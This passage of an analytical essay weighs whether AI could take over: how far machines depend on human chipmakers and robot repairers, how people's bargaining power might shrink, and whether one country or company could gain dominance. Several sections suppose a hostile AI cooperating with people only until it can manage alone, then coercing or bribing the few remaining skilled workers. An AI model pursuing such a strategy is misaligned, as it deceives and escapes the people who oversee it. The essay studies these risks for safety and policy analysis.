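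Other readers complained that titotal had measured the pace of human research, when Yudkowsky was talking about superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because titotal's analysis assumes no intelligence explosion. But titotal also argues that a machine would have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is mostly one of thinking, and that the testing would not take very long. Neither side has much evidence. GPT-5 did a great deal of testing in a robotic laboratory just to make one protein cheaper, though a far more capable system might need much less.

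Yudkowsky and Soares now say their case does not depend on molecular manufacturing, and the takeover story in their book does not use it. If this shortcut turns out to be infeasible, machines would have to rely on ordinary industry.

### Everything that goes into a chip

An AI processor begins as quartz. A furnace turns the quartz into crude silicon, and a chemical works purifies this until it has fewer than one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts the silicon and draws out a single crystal. The crucible for this step requires purer quartz than the furnace does, and only a few mines supply it. Saws and polishing machines then turn the crystal into thin, extremely flat wafers.

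In the chip factory, or fab, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, and etch material away or add a new layer. They repeat this dozens of times, with hundreds of smaller steps along the way, and need special gases, very clean water and steady power throughout. The process takes about 14 to 24 weeks, according to a comment quoted in *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. Other plants then test the chips, cut them apart and mount them beside memory chips from different fabs.

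A newcomer to chipmaking could get nearly every step right and still lose most of its wafers, because small error rates compound over so many steps. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and any serious mistake ruins it. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of the wafers survive. At 99.99%, about 90% do.

Much of the knowledge that prevents these mistakes exists only in engineers' heads. The research group AI Impacts notes that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because knowledge such as which setting stops a particular machine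 from causing a particular fault would disappear with the thousands of people in Taiwan who have it.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could also learn by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. Her first answer holds only if the training happens before the engineers leave. AI that had worked beside a fab's engineers for years could have recorded most of what they knew, but if they left before then, the machines would face Lee's problem.

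The fab also depends on suppliers that earn less than it does. *Contra EY* retells a well-known essay about how many people it takes to make a pencil, including those who supply graphite from Sri Lanka and castor beans for the lacquer. A chip requires far more than a pencil, including the valves, seals and filters in every machine used to make it. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked who would bother to automate all the obscure suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it, much as a single language model learned to write essays and code.

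### Would machines need to keep people around?

Some people find this dependence reassuring. They argue that a machine's best strategy would be to cooperate with the people who run its power stations and make its chips, and that it would be foolish to turn against them. Replacing them would take years of visible construction, and other AI systems, some of them friendly to people, would appear in the meantime.

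AI Impacts gives a careful version of this argument. The processors in a data centre last about five to seven years, and each stage of making new ones depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. If a system with long-term goals got rid of people before testing every skill needed to replace them, it would risk its own survival. People would easily notice the tests, because they would involve running chip plants, which are much harder to hide than bad intentions. The system could try to persuade or coerce skilled workers, but it would need large numbers of them in many countries.

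The usual reply is that machines would benefit from cooperating only until they could manage alone. Until then, a hostile system and a friendly one would both have reason to help people build robots. Secrecy might not be necessary. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and equipment firms to race to automate their own work because automation would be faster and cheaper, so people would proudly build their own replacements. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it never considers the problem from the machine's side. For example, a system short of chips could make its software more efficient and run more copies on the chips it had.

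The argument that machines depend on people is convincing for the near future. A system that broke with humanity in 2026 would lose its electricity first and eventually its chips. But the argument may not hold in 2040, because by then companies might, for ordinary commercial reasons, have built the robots that such a system now lacks.

### Robots in late 2026

Most robots at work today are industrial arms. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as delivery carts and cleaning machines, an increase of 24%. At 9% a year, the number of industrial robots would take eight years to double.

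Humanoid robots are growing much faster from a tiny base, though nobody agrees on how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year. An industry report described by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, gives a fourth:

| Who counted | Which robots | Shipments, January–June 2026 |
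|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers only | More than 30,000 |
| Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body | China only | More than 40,000 |

The two Chinese industry groups, which have an interest in reporting a high number, count more robots in China alone than the research firms count worldwide. Even Counterpoint's figure is almost four times that of a year earlier. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint counted another 16,000 robots in the third quarter, which brought the year's total above 38,000.

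It is harder to find out what these robots do. The Chinese report says that humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes leading manufacturers putting them to work on trial factory lines. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) also reports progress in industry. Yet theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint, and greeting visitors is easier for a robot than repairing a pump.

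Shipment figures also don't measure how long a robot works before it breaks or how often a person has to step in. According to a headline on HumanoidMegaHub, the company RoboForce has reached 99.9% success. If that means a robot handles 99.9% of items correctly, a robot handling one item a minute around the clock would still fail about ten times a week, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

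Robots already help to build robots. For decades, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its robot arms to assemble new ones, but people design them, set up the production lines and repair the equipment. *Contra EY* quotes a 2022 objection that no factory was fully autonomous, because even highly automated ones relied on people to load materials, move half-finished products between lines and do the final assembly or testing. Software has improved greatly since then, but a factory that made robots from raw materials with nobody on site would have to do far more than Fanuc's does.

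### Hands, elbows and brains

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee doubts this because a human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take much longer to develop cheap, durable robots with comparable hands.

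Binder sides with Cotra here. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Factories could redesign their work for machines, for example by fixing a drill to an arm instead of having a robot hold one. Even Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs.

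Lee's stronger argument is about repair. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Binder's $30,000 robot, doing $30 worth of work an hour around the clock, would earn about $5,000 in that time. It would be a bargain if another robot could fit a new $200 motor in an hour, but it would lose money if it had to go back to the factory for a $6,000 overhaul. Whether robots are profitable therefore depends more on repair costs, which nobody has published, than on how much they earn an hour.

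The number of robots could grow fairly quickly once the machines were good enough. Lee imagines a world with 100 million to a billion robots. Counterpoint's count for 2026 will be about 54,000 if the fourth quarter matches the third. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in about ten years, or in about five if production kept growing fourfold. Cotra asks why people wouldn't extrapolate such a trend, as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that production is predictable once it gets going, but thinks reliability isn't. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations years ago, and nobody could say how long the rest would take.

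### The last task in twenty

Binder said that if general-purpose robots arrive but cannot do a few tasks, people freed from other jobs could do them. He expects somebody to automate those tasks before the workers run out.

Suppose an economy employs 100 million people, and machines take over 95% of the hours they work. Five million people can then produce what 100 million did. Once the other 95 million join them in the work that still needs people, output is 20 times its old level. If output doubles every year, this takes a little over four years. After that, each further doubling requires the human share of the work to halve, first from 5% to 2.5%.

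Rare skills would stop this growth much sooner. If only 1,000 people can align the mirrors in a lithography machine and all of them are busy, 95 million former office workers can't help at first. If each expert needs two years to train one more, the number of experts doubles every two years, so the supply of those machines cannot keep doubling every year. AI could loosen this limit by taking over the work that doesn't need the experts' hands. An expert who spends only a tenth of the day on manual work could then, in principle, serve ten times as many machines.

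Distance reduces the gains from automation even when the work is easy. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where robots might do 99% of the job but somebody has to be there for the rest. Suppose each mine needs a person for three minutes in every hour, so that one worker could in principle cover twenty mines. If the next mine is 300 kilometres away, that worker has to stay for the whole hour, and most of the twentyfold gain disappears. Workers can divide their time between machines in one large factory much more easily than between telephone poles, mines and crawl spaces all over the world.

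Even where Binder's argument holds, the economy could grow but would still depend on people. Once output had grown twentyfold, all 100 million people would be working on tasks that machines could not do. Each would support 20 times as much production as before, and a general strike would stop all of it.

### How long would people be needed?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, guesses it will take about 50, and thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens. *Contra EY* estimated at least 30 years, partly because inventions such as the aeroplane and the LED light took decades to go from the laboratory to mass use. Some of that delay came from slow thinking rather than slow building, so it is a poor guide to how long the process would take if the thinking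 were fast.

Lee's experience with physical machines deserves a good deal of weight. Six years after he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work perfectly well, they still weren't everywhere. Given that slow spread, and how little anyone knows about the reliability of today's robots, ten years looks early for an economy that could survive without a single person. But the delivery robots had to make money by delivering cheap lunches. Chips and power stations are worth far more, and their owners would have AI engineers to help them, so 50 years may well be too long.

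People could lose most of their bargaining power before machines became fully independent. Cotra guesses that AI currently relies on tens of millions of people and would like researchers to track the number as it falls. A million workers in dozens of countries would be hard to bribe or threaten, but if there were only a thousand, coercing a few or finding some willing to help might be enough.

Workers' power depends on their skill as much as their numbers. Lee expects that an AI could run a society a decade or more before robots can do everything, by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do, though he hopes they would refuse. These workers would be essential as a group, but a manager could quickly replace any one of them, so they would have power only if they organised. An engineer who was one of 500 people able to repair a certain machine would have some power alone.

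Some strikes would also take effect faster than others. Grid operators could stop a data centre within hours if its backup power ran out, but a strike by chipmakers would take much longer to stop one. If the stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, at least half the chips in use are less than nine months old. With a working life of five to seven years, most would keep running for years after the last fab closed. The owner's stock of chips would stop growing at once, but the owner would have plenty of time to train replacements for the strikers.

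Governments might stop needing most of their citizens even sooner. Binder points out that rulers have always depended on people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped make rulers accountable. Rulers with enough oil income can already ignore their people, and he fears that full automation could put every state in that position. Nearly full automation could be enough. A government that taxed automated factories and defended itself with drones might still need 200,000 technicians, but it could pay them very well and need nothing from the other 50 million people in the country.

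## Could one country's lead become dominance over the rest?

A six-month lead can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If the ability of AI doubles once a year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every two months, they are eight times as capable, even though the follower has not slowed down. The factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the lead:

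| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 5.7 | 23 |

The middle column uses the current pace of METR's time horizon, which is only a rough measure of ability.

If technology advanced at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. A lead of that size would not obviously decide a war, since air forces still fly aircraft designed in the 1970s. At a hundred times today's pace, the same lead would equal fifty years, roughly the time between the armies of 1941 and those of the 1991 Gulf War.

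A country that makes a quarter of the world's output, about the American share, would have to triple its production to match all other countries combined. If its production doubled every year while everyone else's stayed flat, it would pass them in about 19 months.

But the other countries would very likely grow too. If they also double every year, starting one year after the leader, the leader's share rises to 40% and stays there. With a two-year head start, it reaches 57%. Under steady exponential growth, a head start gives the leader a fixed proportional advantage.

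For the gap to keep widening, growth has to speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with a hyperbola:

output at time t = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output, and k sets the pace of growth. In this model, an economy that starts out twice as large as its rival is three times as large once its own output has doubled, and six times as large once its output has grown fivefold. Real growth would eventually level off, and Forethought expects the other economies to catch up once the leader runs out of technology to invent.

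### What the arithmetic leaves out

Countries trade, so they do not grow separately. If the countries that make up the other three-quarters of the world economy traded freely with each other, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce that much together. Forethought also thinks AI could lift the American share alone to about 70%, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already about 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's.

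The leader would also need goods that only other countries make. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third, and points out that a fast-growing economy would soon recover. One that doubled every year would take 19 months. But shortages of particular goods would matter more than the average drop in output. A country cut off from ASML's machines would run short of new chips, the product its lead depends on most. Ending trade gradually would be safer, and Forethought considers it more plausible.

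The hardest objection for Forethought to answer is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Inventing a technology takes much more work than imitating it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. Forethought expects this to continue after AGI because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. German workers, for example, would use American AI systems to learn how to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban American companies from making very profitable sales abroad, harming the US economy in order to harm its rivals' economies more.

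Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Democracies are bad at that kind of effort. A bloc of allies trying to shut out an authoritarian rival might manage it, since export controls on AI chips are already a start.

### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

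Bostrom calls the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, a position that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A country could gain this advantage peacefully by outgrowing all the others, but most writers have a military advantage in mind.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and breaks it into steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage compounds. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons that nobody else can match. Finally, it disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes. In a pitch to investors quoted in the paper, Anthropic made a commercial version of the first step's argument, predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds.

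Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of months could be decisive if it gave one side far superhuman systems while the other had roughly human-level ones. He expected the advantage to hold even against a nuclear power, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on China's own AI.

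In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also take this prospect seriously, but consider it reckless to pursue. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now heads AI at Meta. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple an enemy's power grid with a cyberweapon or overwhelm its army with drones, but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat too. AI might make this possible by locating missile submarines underwater, tracking every mobile launcher, or perfecting missile defence.

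*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out large gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China would watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It also treats an American monopoly as safe for Americans, though the same machines could help a dictator take power in the United States.

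### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks they would. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun a country like that unless it had a powerful ally. Today nobody dares to invade it, and the United States, despite its enormous advantage in tanks, money and warheads, has not even persuaded it to stop building bombs.

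Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A much weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. For AI to change this, the leading country would have to be able to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercept every one that was launched.

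Both must work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 87%. At a 99.9% success rate, it falls to 18%, which few leaders would accept if the surviving weapon might hit their capital. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, so it would not know which success rate to expect.

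The defender can make the job harder by building decoys, choosing its launchers' routes by coin toss, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and printing its codes on paper. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no hostile navy could follow. If missile defences became perfect, a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leading country's cities in advance, as gangs smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

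Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. Rendall and colleagues think this underrates the problem, because people guessing at what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing at how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be confident, but it also applies to a leader planning a first strike, who could not be sure the AI would find every enemy submarine.

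Timing is the weaker point in Fearon's case. Digging tunnels and building decoys takes years, and a country would have to begin before it knew what it was defending against. If the leader did fifty years of weapons research in six months, the old defences might fail before the new ones were ready. Fearon replies that the leader would also need time to turn ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. Fully automated industry would make that delay shorter than he assumes.

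Nuclear deterrence also protects a state less than his argument may suggest. North Korea's bombs have kept its rulers in power, but they have not made the country rich or given it much influence in the world. A nuclear state that fell a hundredfold behind could probably avoid conquest, but it could not stop the leader from setting the terms of trade or taking most of the resources in space.

### How far behind is China?

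The best Chinese models seem to be about four to nine months behind the best American ones in late 2026, although published estimates range from a few weeks to most of a year. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

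Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a record low of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That is higher than the 2.7% from April, so it must come from a different measure. The percentage gap also shrinks when a test gets easy. If one model scores 97% and another 94%, the second scores only 3% lower but makes twice as many mistakes.

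In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which by some measures nearly closed the gap with American models. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only the two newest American models ranked above it, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. But in the government tests described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed far below the newest frontier models at hacking. Hacking is one of the abilities that matter most for military power.

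Part of the disagreement comes from release dates. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies publish new models weeks or months apart, so the gap jumps around even if the underlying progress is smooth. Kimi K3 looked best on the day it came out. By the end of November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying. All these comparisons also leave out unpublished internal models, like the OpenAI model that constructed the exotic spheres.

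A shorter lead in months doesn't have to mean a smaller gap in ability. METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months in early 2025, so a 14-month lead, the longest Epoch has recorded, would have meant a fourfold difference in time horizon. At the present pace, an eight-month lead means an almost fivefold difference.

### Copying from the leader

Much of the copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is far cheaper than discovering how to get good answers independently.

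Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters says distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of their American rivals. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

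Distillation helps rivals follow a leader but is unlikely to put them ahead, and it works only while the leader sells access. A company that kept its best model for its own research would cut off the answers its rivals train on. It would also give up a lot of revenue, so this seems more likely late in an intelligence explosion than early.

Spies could still steal what a company did not sell. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects spying to get much harder once AIs do all the research, because no human employees would be left who knew the secrets or could work for a foreign government. That seems right about leaks from employees, but the model itself is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would have the AI that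 does all the research.

### Why believing in the prize is dangerous

A war over AI could start because leaders believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if nobody had one. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House collection, makes the same point about the race as a whole, arguing that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for peace than how close it really is.

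The oldest danger is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government thinks it has an even chance of winning a war today but would have only a one-in-ten chance in two years. It might prefer to fight now, even if it has no quarrel with its rival, because a future superpower's promise to behave well is hard to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

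Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Most politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked like ordinary business. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

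It would be hard to tell how far ahead one country was. Analysts can count bombers in satellite photos, but they can't measure AI ability that way, and the available tests are often misleading. Two rival countries could each reasonably expect to win a war against the other. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled half its systems.

Fear of a first strike could also push governments to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. A leader who expected to lose contact with the armed forces within minutes would find a system that could retaliate automatically attractive. The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think the idea might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. AI might judge a crisis more calmly than frightened officials, but it might also miss something a human would notice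 or be deceived by the other side, and there would be less time to correct the mistake.

The measures that would keep deterrence working include bombs hidden in foreign cities and missiles that nobody can contact after launch. Each would increase the risk of an accident while reducing the chance of a successful first strike. This makes Fearon's argument less reassuring than it sounds, and Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could create new dangers.

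Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. If export controls shut China out of those chips, China would lose less than before from a war that destroyed the factories, and the loss would badly hurt the United States. American planners who depended on the factories would be more willing to fight for them. Fearon adds that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack, although he expects the technology to favour defenders overall.

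It is unclear whether China is racing for superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find nothing comparable in China's public statements or behaviour. They don't think Washington consistently acts as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a race. If Beijing comes to believe that story, it may start racing out of fear, which would leave both sides less time to make their systems safe.

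### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear could also keep the peace. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that the state would know this beforehand. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state worried about a rival's project would start by spying on it. It could then tamper with the training data or make processors fail more often, as the Stuxnet virus did to Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and in the worst case threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Putting data centres underground would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and could cost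 hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data centres would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

The hoped-for result is a stalemate in which no state dares to make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers, but that it has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. AI powers could likewise agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the centres far from cities, make clear in advance which provocations would lead to which attacks, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots.

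Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before anything has happened, on evidence about what is going on inside a computer. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to reach a firmer conclusion from outside, and its government would have to be willing to risk a war over it.

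Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have made similar criticisms. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of them, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Progress comes in many small steps, and a government that did not go to war over the last step will struggle to justify war over the next.

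Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence. They see it as a possible alternative to racing because it would slow both sides down, but they expect it only to delay advanced AI. They also warn that if developers get good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and every dispute about a training run could become a military crisis.

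Hendrycks and colleagues like secret sabotage because training runs often fail unpredictably, so an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary failure. But a developer that blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again, without learning that a rival had warned it. MAIM seems more useful as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm. The alternative is an agreement to slow down, though checking compliance has its own problems.

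### Countries outside the race

Most countries have no frontier company and no nuclear weapons. Fearon's reasons for thinking the United States and China are safe from each other do not apply to a country that a better-armed neighbour could invade. He notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects the first users of AI-driven weapons to have similar opportunities. Vulnerable countries would have more reason to seek a nuclear-armed ally or build their own bombs.

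Countries trying to keep up may find chips, electricity and factories harder to get than AI itself. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights, which any country can use, trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. But running millions of copies takes chips and electricity, and using the ideas they produce takes factories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has.

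Some outsiders have something the leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea and Germany have large modern industries that AI would make more valuable. How much they gained would depend on competition among the AI companies. In Forethought's German example, the factory owners might keep most of the profit if several American firms competed for their business, but a single firm could charge monopoly prices and take most of it. Outsiders would have this bargaining power only until the leader could supply the same goods itself.

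A country without such industries has less to bargain with, and the Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A difference in growth of roughly 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to explain that fivefold increase in the ratio. If one economy doubled every year and another every two years, the ratio between them would grow fivefold in under five years.

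The slower economy in that example would still grow fivefold in the meantime, so its people could become much better off while their country lost influence. Whether they did would depend on who owned the new factories and whether foreign companies still had a reason to build there once they no longer needed cheap labour.

### From many states to one

Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy. Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If people lost control of the machines, the machines themselves could take that position.

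The leading country could dominate others without conquering them. It could offer protection, cheap goods and new medicines to countries that gave up their own advanced AI, and most might accept. They would remain formally independent but could no longer refuse an important demand. Nuclear powers could hold out for longer. Dominance would therefore most likely be incomplete, with most countries following the leader's orders and a few nuclear-armed states left alone.

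Claiming resources in space might make one country's dominance permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the planet combined. Forethought points out that a country with 90% of world output might lose that position once technology stopped improving and the others caught up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, the others could not catch up, because nothing comparable would be left to claim.

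A group of countries that became dominant together might later split. Forethought imagines a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc would therefore have reason to worry about being left out of the second. A shared ideology might hold the members together, or AI might help them make promises they could not break. A single country would be less exposed to this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away, provided the government was still stronger than the companies that ran the machines.

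## Could a company become stronger than its own government?

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. By that standard, a company would be stronger than its government if officials gave it an order, seriously tried to enforce it, and failed. A large company can often get a tax cut or a new road by asking for it, but that influence alone doesn't make it stronger than the government.

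No frontier AI company could win a contest with its own government today. A judge could freeze its bank accounts, and the police could arrest its executives. To win, a company would have to get around all the ways its government can enforce orders.

### What a state has that a company lacks

The United States has far more armed force than a frontier AI company, with about 1.3 million people on active military duty compared with the company's security guards. The state also makes and enforces the laws that companies rely on. A company can own its models and collect payment from customers only because courts will act against anyone who steals the models or refuses to pay.

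A government can tax a company's profits, whereas the company has to persuade people to give it money. The government also controls the land under the data centres and the grid that powers them, so it can cut off their electricity. It also has legitimacy, meaning that most people accept its right to give orders, so soldiers, tax inspectors and bank clerks carry them out without being threatened.

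A company could catch up with its government fastest in revenue. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and treats this as an early sign of an unprecedented gain in power. Revenue was doubling about every two months. At that pace, it would pass the US federal government's yearly revenue, about $5 trillion, in about 14 months. Growth is very unlikely to continue at that pace, because $5 trillion is about a sixth of everything the United States produces in a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company yet earns even 1% of world output.

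Money is hard to turn into other kinds of power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, which stay surprisingly independent even though people can convert one into another. Apple could afford a larger army than most countries have, but it doesn't have one because the law forbids it and the government would notice if it tried to build one.

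A rich company may also depend on other companies. Anthropic raised nearly $94 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 27* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. But Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) describes Anthropic's business as highly dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government that wanted to stop Anthropic could start by giving orders to those three companies.

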